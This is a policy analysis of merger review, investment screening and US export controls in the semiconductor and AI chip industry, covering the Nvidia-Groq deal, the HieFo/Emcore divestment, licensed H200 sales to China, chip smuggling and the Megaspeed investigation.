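Groq designs chips for inference, which means running AI models after they are trained. On 24 December 2025, Groq and Nvidia announced a deal. Nvidia would pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hire many of its key employees, including its chief executive and president, according to a letter to Nvidia's chief executive from two Democratic senators (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026). Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion. Investors had valued the whole of Groq at about $6.9 billion three months before the deal.

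American merger reporting rules apply when one company acquires another's shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, because the owner gives up the rights that the buyer gets. A non-exclusive licence normally doesn't, since the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Hiring people doesn't count either. Nvidia and Groq did not file, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, so they avoided the waiting period that an outright purchase would have brought.

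The agencies still had some power over the deal even though it was signed as a licence. The Clayton Act, the main American merger law, lets an agency challenge a harmful acquisition of assets even years later, whether or not anyone had to report it. Under the notification rules, the agencies must also disregard devices meant to avoid a filing and look at the substance of the transaction.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. It opened the case soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report that Reuters summarised in September 2026. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January that his agency would investigate such deals by large technology companies. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged both agencies not to let the companies avoid ordinary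 merger review. In their March letter, Warren and Blumenthal wrote that the Groq deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". The letter, which had no power to stop the deal, asked Nvidia for more details of the terms.

Nvidia replied that it had not acquired Groq, which remained an independent business, according to Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia-Groq Deal, Should You Be Worried*. Merger review usually depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and formally control of Groq has not. A rival could license the same designs, and the engineers can leave Nvidia whenever they like. A policy argument also supports Nvidia, since treating recruitment as a merger would make it harder for engineers to change jobs and might make investors slower to fund start-ups that they could not easily sell.

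The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that everything Nvidia says could be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before. The price supports this. Hardly anyone would pay more than twice a company's value for designs it could still sell to others, unless the people who made them came with them. A rival that bought the same licence now would get the designs without the team. The argument about job mobility is a good reason to leave ordinary recruitment alone, but a weak defence of paying the employer billions.

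Authorities outside the United States have accepted that a licence combined with hiring can amount to a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection for a licence and hired most of its staff, including its chief executive. That September, Britain's CMA decided that the team and its know-how counted as a business, which allowed it to review the deal. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered the arrangement a merger, but could not review it after the seven national authorities that had asked it to do so withdrew their requests. The German competition authority agreed in principle but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for it to review the deal.

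Even if it won that point, the Justice Department would still have to show that Groq, a small company, was likely to have become a serious competitor. It would then need a remedy, and although a court could cancel the licence or order Nvidia to help Groq rebuild, it could not make the engineers return. The Next Web reports that Nvidia has since made a similar deal with Poolside, an AI start-up, paying $6 billion to license its model-building system and hiring 109 of its staff.

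### Emcore and HieFo

A president did undo a much smaller deal. On 30 April 2024 HieFo bought the digital chips business of Emcore, a New Jersey company that makes navigation sensors for aerospace and defence. HieFo paid $2.92 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026). The business made laser chips from indium phosphide, a compound semiconductor, at a plant in Alhambra, California. These chips turn electrical signals into the light that carries data through optical fibres, including those inside and between data centres.

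HieFo is a Delaware company founded by Genzao Zhang and Harry Moore, but CFIUS could still review its purchase because a company counts as foreign if a foreigner controls it. The president's order described HieFo as "controlled by a citizen of the People's Republic of China" (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer*, 2026).

HieFo did not notify CFIUS before closing its purchase from Emcore. The committee identified the sale through its programme for finding unreported deals, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Strikes Again*. The programme's staff search press reports and commercial databases, and take tips from the public and referrals from other agencies. The companies had announced the sale publicly, but HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the staff had started investigating.

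CFIUS was concerned that HieFo might gain access to Emcore's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and might divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States, according to the Treasury statement quoted in Mondaq's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer*. HieFo could not resolve these concerns, according to EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*. On 2 January 2026, 20 months after the purchase, Trump ordered it to sell everything it had bought and gave it 180 days to do so. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) puts the deadline at 1 July. Britain had acted a little faster against Nexperia at Newport.

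The sale took two months. Semtech, a California chip company, bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash after CFIUS raised no objection, according to Semiconductor Today's *Semtech expands data-center portfolio by acquiring HieFo for $34m* (2026). Semtech plans to expand production and hire more people in Alhambra.

The order dealt well with the risk to supply, because the plant, equipment and contracts now belong to an American company. Knowledge is much harder to recover. People who studied Emcore's designs during those 20 months still know what they learned, and nobody can rule out remaining copies of files. The damage may have been small here. HieFo began as a management buyout and kept the key scientists and engineers, according to a summary in Caixin Global's *Trump Orders Chinese-Controlled Firm to Unwind Purchase of US Chip Assets* (2026). The same people therefore had much of the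 know-how before and after the sale. The president's order relied on what HieFo "might" do, and did not accuse it of having sent any technology to China.

HieFo sold for nearly 12 times what it had paid for the business. Not all of the difference was profit, because its owners had also spent money on restarting production. Still, an order with this outcome will not lead many buyers to file for review.

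### Wider powers and the objection about certainty

European governments have mostly responded to the Illumina judgment by passing call-in laws. Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden have powers like Italy's, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:ai referral*. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, said in June 2026 that nine EU countries had such powers and another 12 would get them in the coming years. China used the same kind of power to review Synopsys's purchase of Ansys.

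Germany and Austria added merger review thresholds based on the price of a deal, which cover purchases of expensive start-ups with few sales. Companies can check before signing whether a deal meets such a threshold. But these thresholds miss cheap purchases of important technology, and they apply only if the target does enough business in the country.

Companies object to the uncertainty that call-in powers create. A buyer has to agree an outside date, arrange financing and perhaps promise a break fee without knowing whether an authority will step in, possibly after the deal has closed. Gray called the powers "pro-business" because countries such as Ireland had raised their ordinary filing thresholds at the same time. Ireland reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025 and expected the new thresholds to remove about half of them. Gray said that nearly every country except Italy had called in only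 one deal. His figures suggest that business as a whole benefits, though large technology companies that buy start-ups face most of the uncertainty and are spared few filings.

Gray also warned that if Nvidia wins its case, countries will have to review the same deal separately and at different times, which he called a "huge headache". The ruling would protect Nvidia from Brussels, but the company could still face a string of national call-ins.

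Authorities have also examined partnerships in which a large company invests in an AI developer without buying it. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. That month, the European Commission asked companies for their views on competition in generative AI, and it published a policy brief in September, according to the OECD. The CMA looked at five deals between large technology companies and AI developers, and found that only Microsoft's with Inflection was a merger it could review. After examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for 15 months, the CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

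## How the cases compare on tools, speed and conflicts between states

In the table below, days run from the announcement of a deal until it ended or received its last approval. The British and American governments reviewed the Newport and Emcore purchases only after completion, so the count for those two starts at completion. "Silence" means the contract or offer expired without a decision.

| Deal | Value | Tool and deciding state | Outcome | Days | Buyer's payment for failure |
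|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom and Qualcomm | $130 billion | Investment screening, US | President's prohibition | 126 | None, no agreement signed |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | $700 million | Merger control, EU | Approval | About 240 | None |
| Nvidia and Mellanox | $6.9 billion | Merger control, China | Approval with conditions | 402 | None |
| GlobalWafers and Siltronic | €4.4 billion | Investment screening, Germany | Silence | About 420 | €50 million |
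| AMD and Xilinx | $35 billion | Merger control, China | Approval with conditions | 471 | None |
| Nexperia and Newport | £63 million | Investment screening, UK | Order to sell | 499 | None |
| Nvidia and Arm | $40 billion | Merger control, US, UK and EU | Lawsuit and two in-depth reviews, then withdrawal | About 510 | $1.25 billion, paid in advance |
| Synopsys and Ansys | $35 billion | Merger control, China | Approval with conditions | 545 | None |
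| Intel and Tower | $5.4 billion | Merger control, China | Silence | 546 | $353 million |
| HieFo and Emcore's chip business | $2.92 million | Investment screening, US | President's order to sell | 612 | None |
| Applied Materials and Kokusai | $3.5 billion | Merger control, China | Silence | About 630 | $154 million |
| Qualcomm and NXP | $44 billion | Merger control, China | Silence | About 640 | $2 billion |

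Nvidia's deal with Groq has no outcome yet. The Dutch order against Nexperia has no comparable figure because it came nearly six years after Wingtech bought control and responded to the owner's conduct rather than to the purchase.

### What the durations measure

Ten of the twelve deals took between 13 and 21 months, whatever the result. Synopsys received China's approval on day 545, and Intel's contract with Tower expired on day 546. Intel might not have won approval even with a longer contract like Synopsys's, but SAMR would have had to keep the review open longer or make a decision.

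The size of a deal had no visible effect on its speed. The largest bid in the table ended in 126 days, and the smallest purchase took 612. Broadcom's case moved fast because officials feared losing their power over the deal once it became an American company. At Newport, 324 of the 499 days passed before British ministers called the purchase in, and the review took the other 175.

The companies also caused some of the delay. Nvidia notified the European Commission of the Arm deal almost a year after signing, so the Commission had been reviewing the formal filing for only five months when Nvidia withdrew.

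Contested mergers in other industries take about as long. In-depth EU reviews averaged 15.5 months in 2025, according to *DAMITT Q1 2026*, the law firm Dechert's count of major merger investigations. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that in-depth US reviews with a published outcome averaged 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, down from more than 12 for most of 2025. In China, conditional approvals took an average of 363 days in 2023, according to Chambers. Ordinary mergers are much quicker, with first-stage clearances without conditions averaging 18 working days in 2025 across the jurisdictions surveyed in A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane*.

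### AMD and Xilinx, the deal that passed

In October 2020, six weeks after Nvidia announced its bid for Arm, AMD agreed to buy Xilinx, which made field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. On 10 February 2022, two days after Nvidia gave up on Arm, AMD (2022) announced that it had every approval it needed.

What the target sold probably mattered more than the buyer's size in the different outcomes of Nvidia's bid for Arm and AMD's for Xilinx. Arm licensed designs to Nvidia's competitors, which had no quick substitute, while Xilinx mainly sold finished chips to companies that did not compete with AMD. A TechSpective columnist attributed the difference to size, arguing that regulators saw AMD as a small company competing with giants and Nvidia as a giant. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia had bought Mellanox less than two years earlier.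 The columnist's suggestion that AMD might have been able to buy Arm is also doubtful, because AMD already controls the x86 architecture jointly with Intel, and buying Arm would have given it a hold on both main architectures.

SAMR approved AMD's purchase of Xilinx on condition that AMD treat customers alike on price, delivery time and after-sales service, according to Global Times' *China's market regulator conditionally approves Advanced Micro Devices' planned purchase of Xilinx* (2022). The conditions last at least six years, until January 2028, after which AMD can apply to have them removed and SAMR will decide. In January 2022 SAMR also approved GlobalWafers' purchase of Siltronic, on condition that the merged company sell part of its business and supply customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to Ashurst's *SAMR conditionally approves two mergers in the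 technology sector*. That deal collapsed ten days later because Germany had not made a decision on it.

### How often each authority refuses

Most chip mergers go through as AMD's did or more easily, so the table gives too much weight to failures. From 2016 to 2020 the Chinese authorities completed 72 reviews of chip mergers and attached conditions to six (8.3%), compared with 1% for mergers of all kinds, according to *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews*. The conditional approvals took 230 days on average for chips and 293 for other industries. These figures are evidence against the suspicion that China drags out chip reviews in particular, but they leave out Qualcomm's bid for NXP, which expired in the same period without a decision.

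Refusals are also rare across all industries.

| Authority | Period | Cases | Prohibited | Approved with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, merger control | September 1990 to May 2025 | 9,647 | 33 (0.3%) | 512 (5.3%) |
| SAMR, China's merger control | 2025 | 706 | 1 (0.1%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| CFIUS, US investment screening | 2025 notices | 207 | 2 (1.0%) | 15 (7.2%) |
| British investment screening | Year to March 2026 | 1,220 | 1 (0.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |

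The totals come from the European Commission and CFIUS themselves, and from Chambers for SAMR. The British row combines the number of notified deals from Bristows, a law firm, with the number of orders from Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The rows are not strictly comparable because companies must notify the European Commission and SAMR of most large mergers but can choose whether to notify CFIUS of many deals.

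Authorities end more deals than they formally prohibit. The Commission opened 304 in-depth investigations over those 35 years. It prohibited 33 deals, and companies withdrew another 56 at that stage. Nearly three in ten of these cases ended without a merger, although some companies will have withdrawn for their own reasons. In the United States, presidents made nine decisions on 2,263 CFIUS notices between 2016 and 2025. In 2025, companies dropped seven deals over CFIUS's objections or terms, while the president prohibited two.

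China's rate of intervention varies widely from year to year. Wolters Kluwer counts four prohibitions or conditional approvals in 2023, one in 2024 and six in 2025, all six in June or later. The only prohibition in the table involved two Chinese pharmaceutical companies, and SAMR has not formally prohibited any of the chip deals described here.

The American competition agencies also bring few cases. They concluded 16 significant merger investigations in 2025, the second-lowest number in 15 years, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*. In the first half of 2026 they reached seven settlements and filed no new lawsuits against mergers, according to *DAMITT Q2 2026*. A prohibition rate for Britain's CMA would measure something different, because companies don't have to notify it of mergers and it chooses which unreported deals to examine.

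These counts exclude mergers that companies never proposed. Modrich and Williams (2022), writing for the data company S&P Global, reported 69 chip deals in 2021, down from 130 in 2012. They quote an analyst who thought the big chip companies had become "a little bit gun shy" about buying others outright. Regulation may explain some of the fall, but a decade of mergers had also left fewer companies to buy.

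### The United States, the EU, Britain and China on the five tests

Each rating below is based on one or two cases, so it is a judgement about how a government handled chip deals and only weak evidence about the state as a whole.

| | Legal reach | Information | Speed | Follow-through | Strength against other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Medium | Uneven | Medium | Strong |
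| European Union | Medium | Strong | Medium | Barely tested | Weak |
| United Kingdom | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium | Barely tested |
| China | Strong | Strong | Weak | Medium | Strong |

The US president could stop a bidder based in Singapore and, because a Chinese citizen controlled a Delaware company, could order it to sell the business it had bought from Emcore. It is less clear that US law covers a licence like Groq's, and CFIUS has no power over an American buyer that cuts a chip designer's research.

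CFIUS actively searches for unreported deals. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. Even so, HieFo owned the Emcore business for 20 months before the president acted.

The speed of a review depends on how urgent the case is and on whether Congress keeps the government funded. The president blocked Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm 42 days after Qualcomm filed its notice with CFIUS. But CFIUS reported to Congress that lapses in government funding had stopped the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total. The longest lapse in 2026 affected only part of the Department of Homeland Security, but it stopped the deadlines for the whole committee.

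The member agencies made 40 site visits in 2025 to check compliance with 234 agreements and conditions. They made 79 visits in 2024, when the committee also imposed five penalties, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The shutdown probably explains some of the drop in visits.

The best evidence of American strength is that Nvidia obeyed Washington's export rules even though SAMR might punish it for doing so. But the United States could not make China approve the NXP deal.

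**European Union.** The Illumina judgment took away the Commission's power over deals that no member state could review itself. The law firm McDermott, in *Q2 2026 EU and UK M&A news* (2026), calls referral to the Commission a less dependable way to get a small deal examined. The Commission also cannot veto a merger on public security grounds. The merger regulation leaves that power to member states, which may use it even when the Commission has jurisdiction over the merger's effect on competition, as The Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains.

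Once it has a case, the Commission gets good information, as it did from Run:ai's competitors. Its reviews are slow but have deadlines that companies can plan around.

These cases offer little evidence of how well the Commission supervises a chipmaker. Synopsys sold its optical business, as the EU and other authorities wanted, but a sale is the easiest remedy to check. The rating for strength against other states is based on the Dutch case, because no chip case set the Commission itself against another government. The Dutch minister kept Nexperia's European factories under his protection, but he could not secure supplies from its Chinese plants for European carmakers until Washington and Beijing had struck a deal.

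British law set a turnover threshold of £1 million for reviewing the Arm bid, and it let ministers undo the Newport purchase after the buyer had completed it. Officials also look for deals that companies haven't reported. In the year to March 2026, they called in six of these for review, along with 54 of the 1,220 deals that companies had reported.

Britain's main weakness was speed. Ministers knew about Newport from the start but took 16 months to order a sale, and they spent almost four months deciding what to do with the CMA's report on Arm. Nexperia complied with the order, and Vishay took over the plant 16 months later. But the CMA doubted that it could police Nvidia's promises about Arm. China protested over Newport but did not retaliate, so it is unclear how Britain would have handled the pressure that the Dutch faced.

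China's market regulator, SAMR, required two American companies with little turnover in China to file for approval, and both did. It hears from Chinese ministries, customers and competitors before it decides, so it tends to know what a merger would mean for Chinese industry.

SAMR's slow reviews are harder to score. Three chip merger agreements expired while awaiting Chinese approval. SAMR passes the test of speed if officials used the delays to end the deals, but fails it if they were simply overloaded.

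Chinese orders to undo a deal have been effective. Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June 2026, about two months after China ordered it to undo the purchase, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). SAMR's supervision of Nvidia has been less effective, since the investigation it opened in December 2024 still has no final result. No foreign government has forced China to approve a chip merger, but China has not been able to make Nvidia supply what American law forbids.

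### When governments want different things

When several authorities object to the same deal, as they did with Nvidia and Arm, each is in its easiest position, because the company cannot play one off against another and no government bears the blame alone. This also makes each authority's own strength hard to judge. Britain might have blocked the Arm deal by itself, but it never had to because the FTC sued.

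Governments come into conflict when one gives no decision on a merger that the rest approve. China ended the NXP deal this way after American, European and Japanese authorities had approved it, and later did the same to the Kokusai and Tower deals. Germany also let the GlobalWafers deal lapse after China and others had approved it. The governments in favour have no legal remedy. They can only offer something in exchange for approval, and must do so before the outside date. Xi Jinping's willingness to approve the NXP deal came four months after that date.

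The hardest conflict for a company comes when one country requires what another forbids. Nvidia promised SAMR that it would keep supplying Chinese customers, and American law then restricted what it could supply. Synopsys narrowly avoided this conflict because the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software 12 days before SAMR imposed a supply duty. When a regulator blocks a merger by not ruling, the problem ends with the merger contract, but a conflict over supply can last as long as the company's promise. AMD faces the same risk until 2028, because it also sells chips that the United States restricts and must treat Chinese customers equally.

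Nexperia does not fit any of these patterns. The Dutch minister's order was valid in the Netherlands, and China did not need to overrule it. China stopped exports from plants on its own territory, where the order did not apply. Even when a government's law works as intended, a government that controls the other end of the production chain can still prevail.

### Refusing a deal and supervising a promise

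The cases give some reason to doubt the common view that a blocked merger is a sign of a strong state. A government that withholds approval needs hardly anyone to enforce its decision, because the companies will not close a deal illegally in a large market and their contract ends on a date that they chose. It can also withhold approval without announcing it, whereas British ministers must publish a notice of every final order, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), and a US president must announce a decision publicly.

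A refusal that takes a government little effort works mainly because of the size of its market. Qualcomm sold too much in China to ignore SAMR. If a small country with an identical law and better officials refused a merger, the companies might stop selling there rather than give up the deal. This bargaining power is useful to a government, but it is different from the ability to carry out decisions.

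Blocking a merger can take skill. The FTC had to prepare for a trial over Arm, and the CMA had to work out how Nvidia might profit from harming its rivals in seven different markets. Undoing a completed purchase is harder, because someone has to find a buyer and keep the factory running, and knowledge has already spread. The Newport and Emcore cases are better evidence of state capacity than any of the three in which China gave no decision, even though the deals were tiny.

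Supervising a promise takes still more work, and for longer. Under a CFIUS agreement, a company may have to separate its computer networks, keep certain equipment in the United States, accept a government-approved security officer, or get permission before it changes where it stores data. Officials then read its reports, inspect its records, interview its staff and hire outside auditors to check the rest. In 2025 CFIUS ended 23 agreements and added about 15 through approved deals, and the total stays above 200 from year to year. It made 40 site visits for 234 agreements, so even a government with this much capacity for supervision made visits for at most about one in six.

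China relies on the merger promises that are hardest to check, and it has few people to check them. *Merger Remedies in China in 2022* (Ren, Zhang and Shi, 2023) examined SAMR's five conditional approvals that year and highlighted how common one remedy had become, the duty to continue supply on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. To verify compliance, an official would have to know what each customer in China paid, when the goods arrived and what terms customers elsewhere got.

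SAMR may not need to verify a company's promise. Even if nobody supervises the promise, a regulator can later accuse the company of breaking it, at a time that suits the regulator's government. SAMR took more than four years to open a case against Nvidia, and did so a week after new American chip controls. This approach works well as leverage and takes few staff, but it did not get Chinese customers the chips that the promise was supposed to secure, which supervision is meant to do.

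The rate at which a government prohibits deals therefore does not prove that its powers are weak or strong. British final orders fell from 17 to nine in the latest year while notifications rose by 15%. Dechert suggests that the government may be becoming more selective, but it could equally have seen fewer dangerous deals or been less willing to impose conditions that officials would have to monitor for years.

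## US export controls as a test of control over chips after they are sold

Merger review happens once, when companies need permission to complete a deal. An AI chip stays useful for years after it is sold, and in that time its owner can resell it, ship it abroad or rent out its computing power over the internet without any merger authority learning of it. A government that wanted to govern AI through its hardware would have to track chips after the sale. The closest existing attempt is the US effort, since 2022, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

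### How the rules choose chips and buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which stopped Synopsys's sales to China for five weeks in 2025, also runs the controls on AI chips. American law lets it control foreign-made products that depend on American technology. TSMC uses American machines and software to make advanced chips, so the rules apply even to a chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

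An exporter needs a licence if the chip is powerful enough and the buyer or destination is restricted. The Bureau measures power mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. Since October 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips also need one if their performance is high for their size.

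Designers can work around a fixed threshold, as Nvidia did with its slower chips for China. The October 2022 rules covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia gave the H800 a slower connection but let it calculate as fast as the banned H100. After the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap, Nvidia designed the H20, which has half the permitted total processing performance but fast memory that helps in running trained models.

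| Chip | Approximate TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | Licence required since August 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Free to sell until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Free to sell until April 2025, licences granted from August 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
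| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau refuses a licence unless the applicant can show an exceptional reason, while a case-by-case review has no default answer. Companies on the Entity List, such as Wingtech, need licences for many other American goods. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, but that list does not itself block exports.

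### Licensed sales to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Both limits are just above the MI325X's specifications, so the Bureau seems to have chosen them to fit products Trump had already said he would allow.

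The exporter has to certify several things:

- The sale will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that they need.
- China will receive no more than half as many units of the product as American customers have.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

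American officials can check the first three conditions from the United States, using sales records and laboratory reports. The fourth resembles the promises about conduct that China's SAMR requires from merging companies, but it is harder to check because American inspectors would be working in China.

The buyers also helped draft the conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, had sent him a draft. Teter passed it to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits, and presented the companies' position on a call between American agencies at Kessler's request. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which the committee's Republican majority wrote. Regulators often ask companies whether a condition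 is workable, as SAMR did over Mellanox, but here the companies that the conditions were meant to restrain commented through a seller that wanted the sale.

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish some in November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026.

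ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou could buy 75,000 each, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised Nvidia's Mellanox promises, said that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That share matches the approvals, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 31% of the approved chips. But the Bureau's tables are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and some buyers were added to the list only after getting their licences.

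Few of the licensed H200 chips have arrived. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. China's state planning agency was approving purchases one at a time and wanted most of the licensed chips kept in Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Even if five companies received 10,000 each, deliveries would be less than 6% of what Washington approved.

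### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese AI developer can put chips in a data centre in Malaysia and use them from Beijing without importing them. To prevent this, since November 2023 the Bureau has required a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and absorbed the 2023 requirement for the most powerful ones. In May the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the new rule. Exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

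*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. The administration had promised a replacement rule but had not issued one by June 2026. In May 2026, Congress's audit office decided that the press release was a rule and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. The decision changed little because the office cannot make the Bureau enforce anything.

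The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. It also told genuine data centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using chips they already held. The Bureau told Quartz (2026) that it was only clarifying an old rule, though news reports often treated the guidance as a new one.

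Tom's Hardware reports that critics believe Chinese subsidiaries abroad bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the meantime, though the number is uncertain and some of the purchases may have been lawful. The Bureau's position is awkward either way. If the requirement applied throughout, as the Bureau maintains, unlicensed sales on that scale were mass violations, yet it has told data centres they can keep running the chips. If exporters reasonably thought the requirement had lapsed, the government's careless drafting left a gap in its main AI policy for a year.

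### Smuggling and the people who look for it

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so estimates depend on the evidence smugglers leave. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China since Washington tightened the rules that spring. The figure is a minimum because the reporters relied on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, which reveal only deals that left documents or involved people willing to talk. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips, more than ByteDance and Tencent together had received legally by August 2026.

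In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who had allegedly set up a company just after the 2022 controls, bought Nvidia products through it and shipped them to China using freight companies in Malaysia. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing NBC. If prosecutors prove that figure, this scheme alone moved more than the newspaper's minimum for the whole trade, though possibly over a longer period.

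The Bureau has few people to find such schemes. It had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, who visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. Its budget, about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025, has to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The $2.5 billion in the March case is about 13 times that annual budget. The Bureau therefore depends heavily on sellers to notice when something is wrong.

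### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, was a customer of Nvidia. American officials noticed "suspicious activity" at the company in 2024 and worried that its chips were going to restricted destinations, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May, American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. They inspected the company in Singapore with local police in June, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

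In 2025, Nvidia began checking whether chips it had sold were where they were supposed to be. It could not check one site in Malaysia because the Malaysian government refused it access, and Teter testified that this led him to block sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News. He could not remember how many servers Nvidia had failed to locate. According to the House committee, he also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to find up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are a small share of those in a large data centre, and records are often slightly wrong, but at similar prices they would be worth about $2 million.

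The American agencies date the sales block to June 2025, but Teter dates it to October. If Teter is right, Megaspeed could have kept buying for four months after inspectors visited it. The block may also have been incomplete, because Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that use its chips and sell in Southeast Asia. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but it knows less about who has the chips after each resale.

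Nvidia's dealings with the investigators are also in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report in which unnamed sources said that Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited Kessler's permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Teter testified that he had asked about the case and that officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

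Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since told Congress that he had an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive until August 2025. Teter learned of it only in November 2026. When the committee asked whether his approach to officials had been a favour to her, he said one "must consider the possibility", but also that he had been trying to act in Nvidia's interests. No charges against Megaspeed were public at the start of December 2026.

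The American government could compel records from Nvidia because Nvidia is American. It needed Singapore's help to visit Megaspeed, and Nvidia needed Malaysia's permission to see the chips. More than two years after officials first suspected Megaspeed, they have not said publicly whether any of its chips went to China. HieFo's plant, by contrast, was in California, and it had a new owner within two months of the president's order.

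### Bills to make chips confirm their location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require sellers to track where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips as ways to do this.

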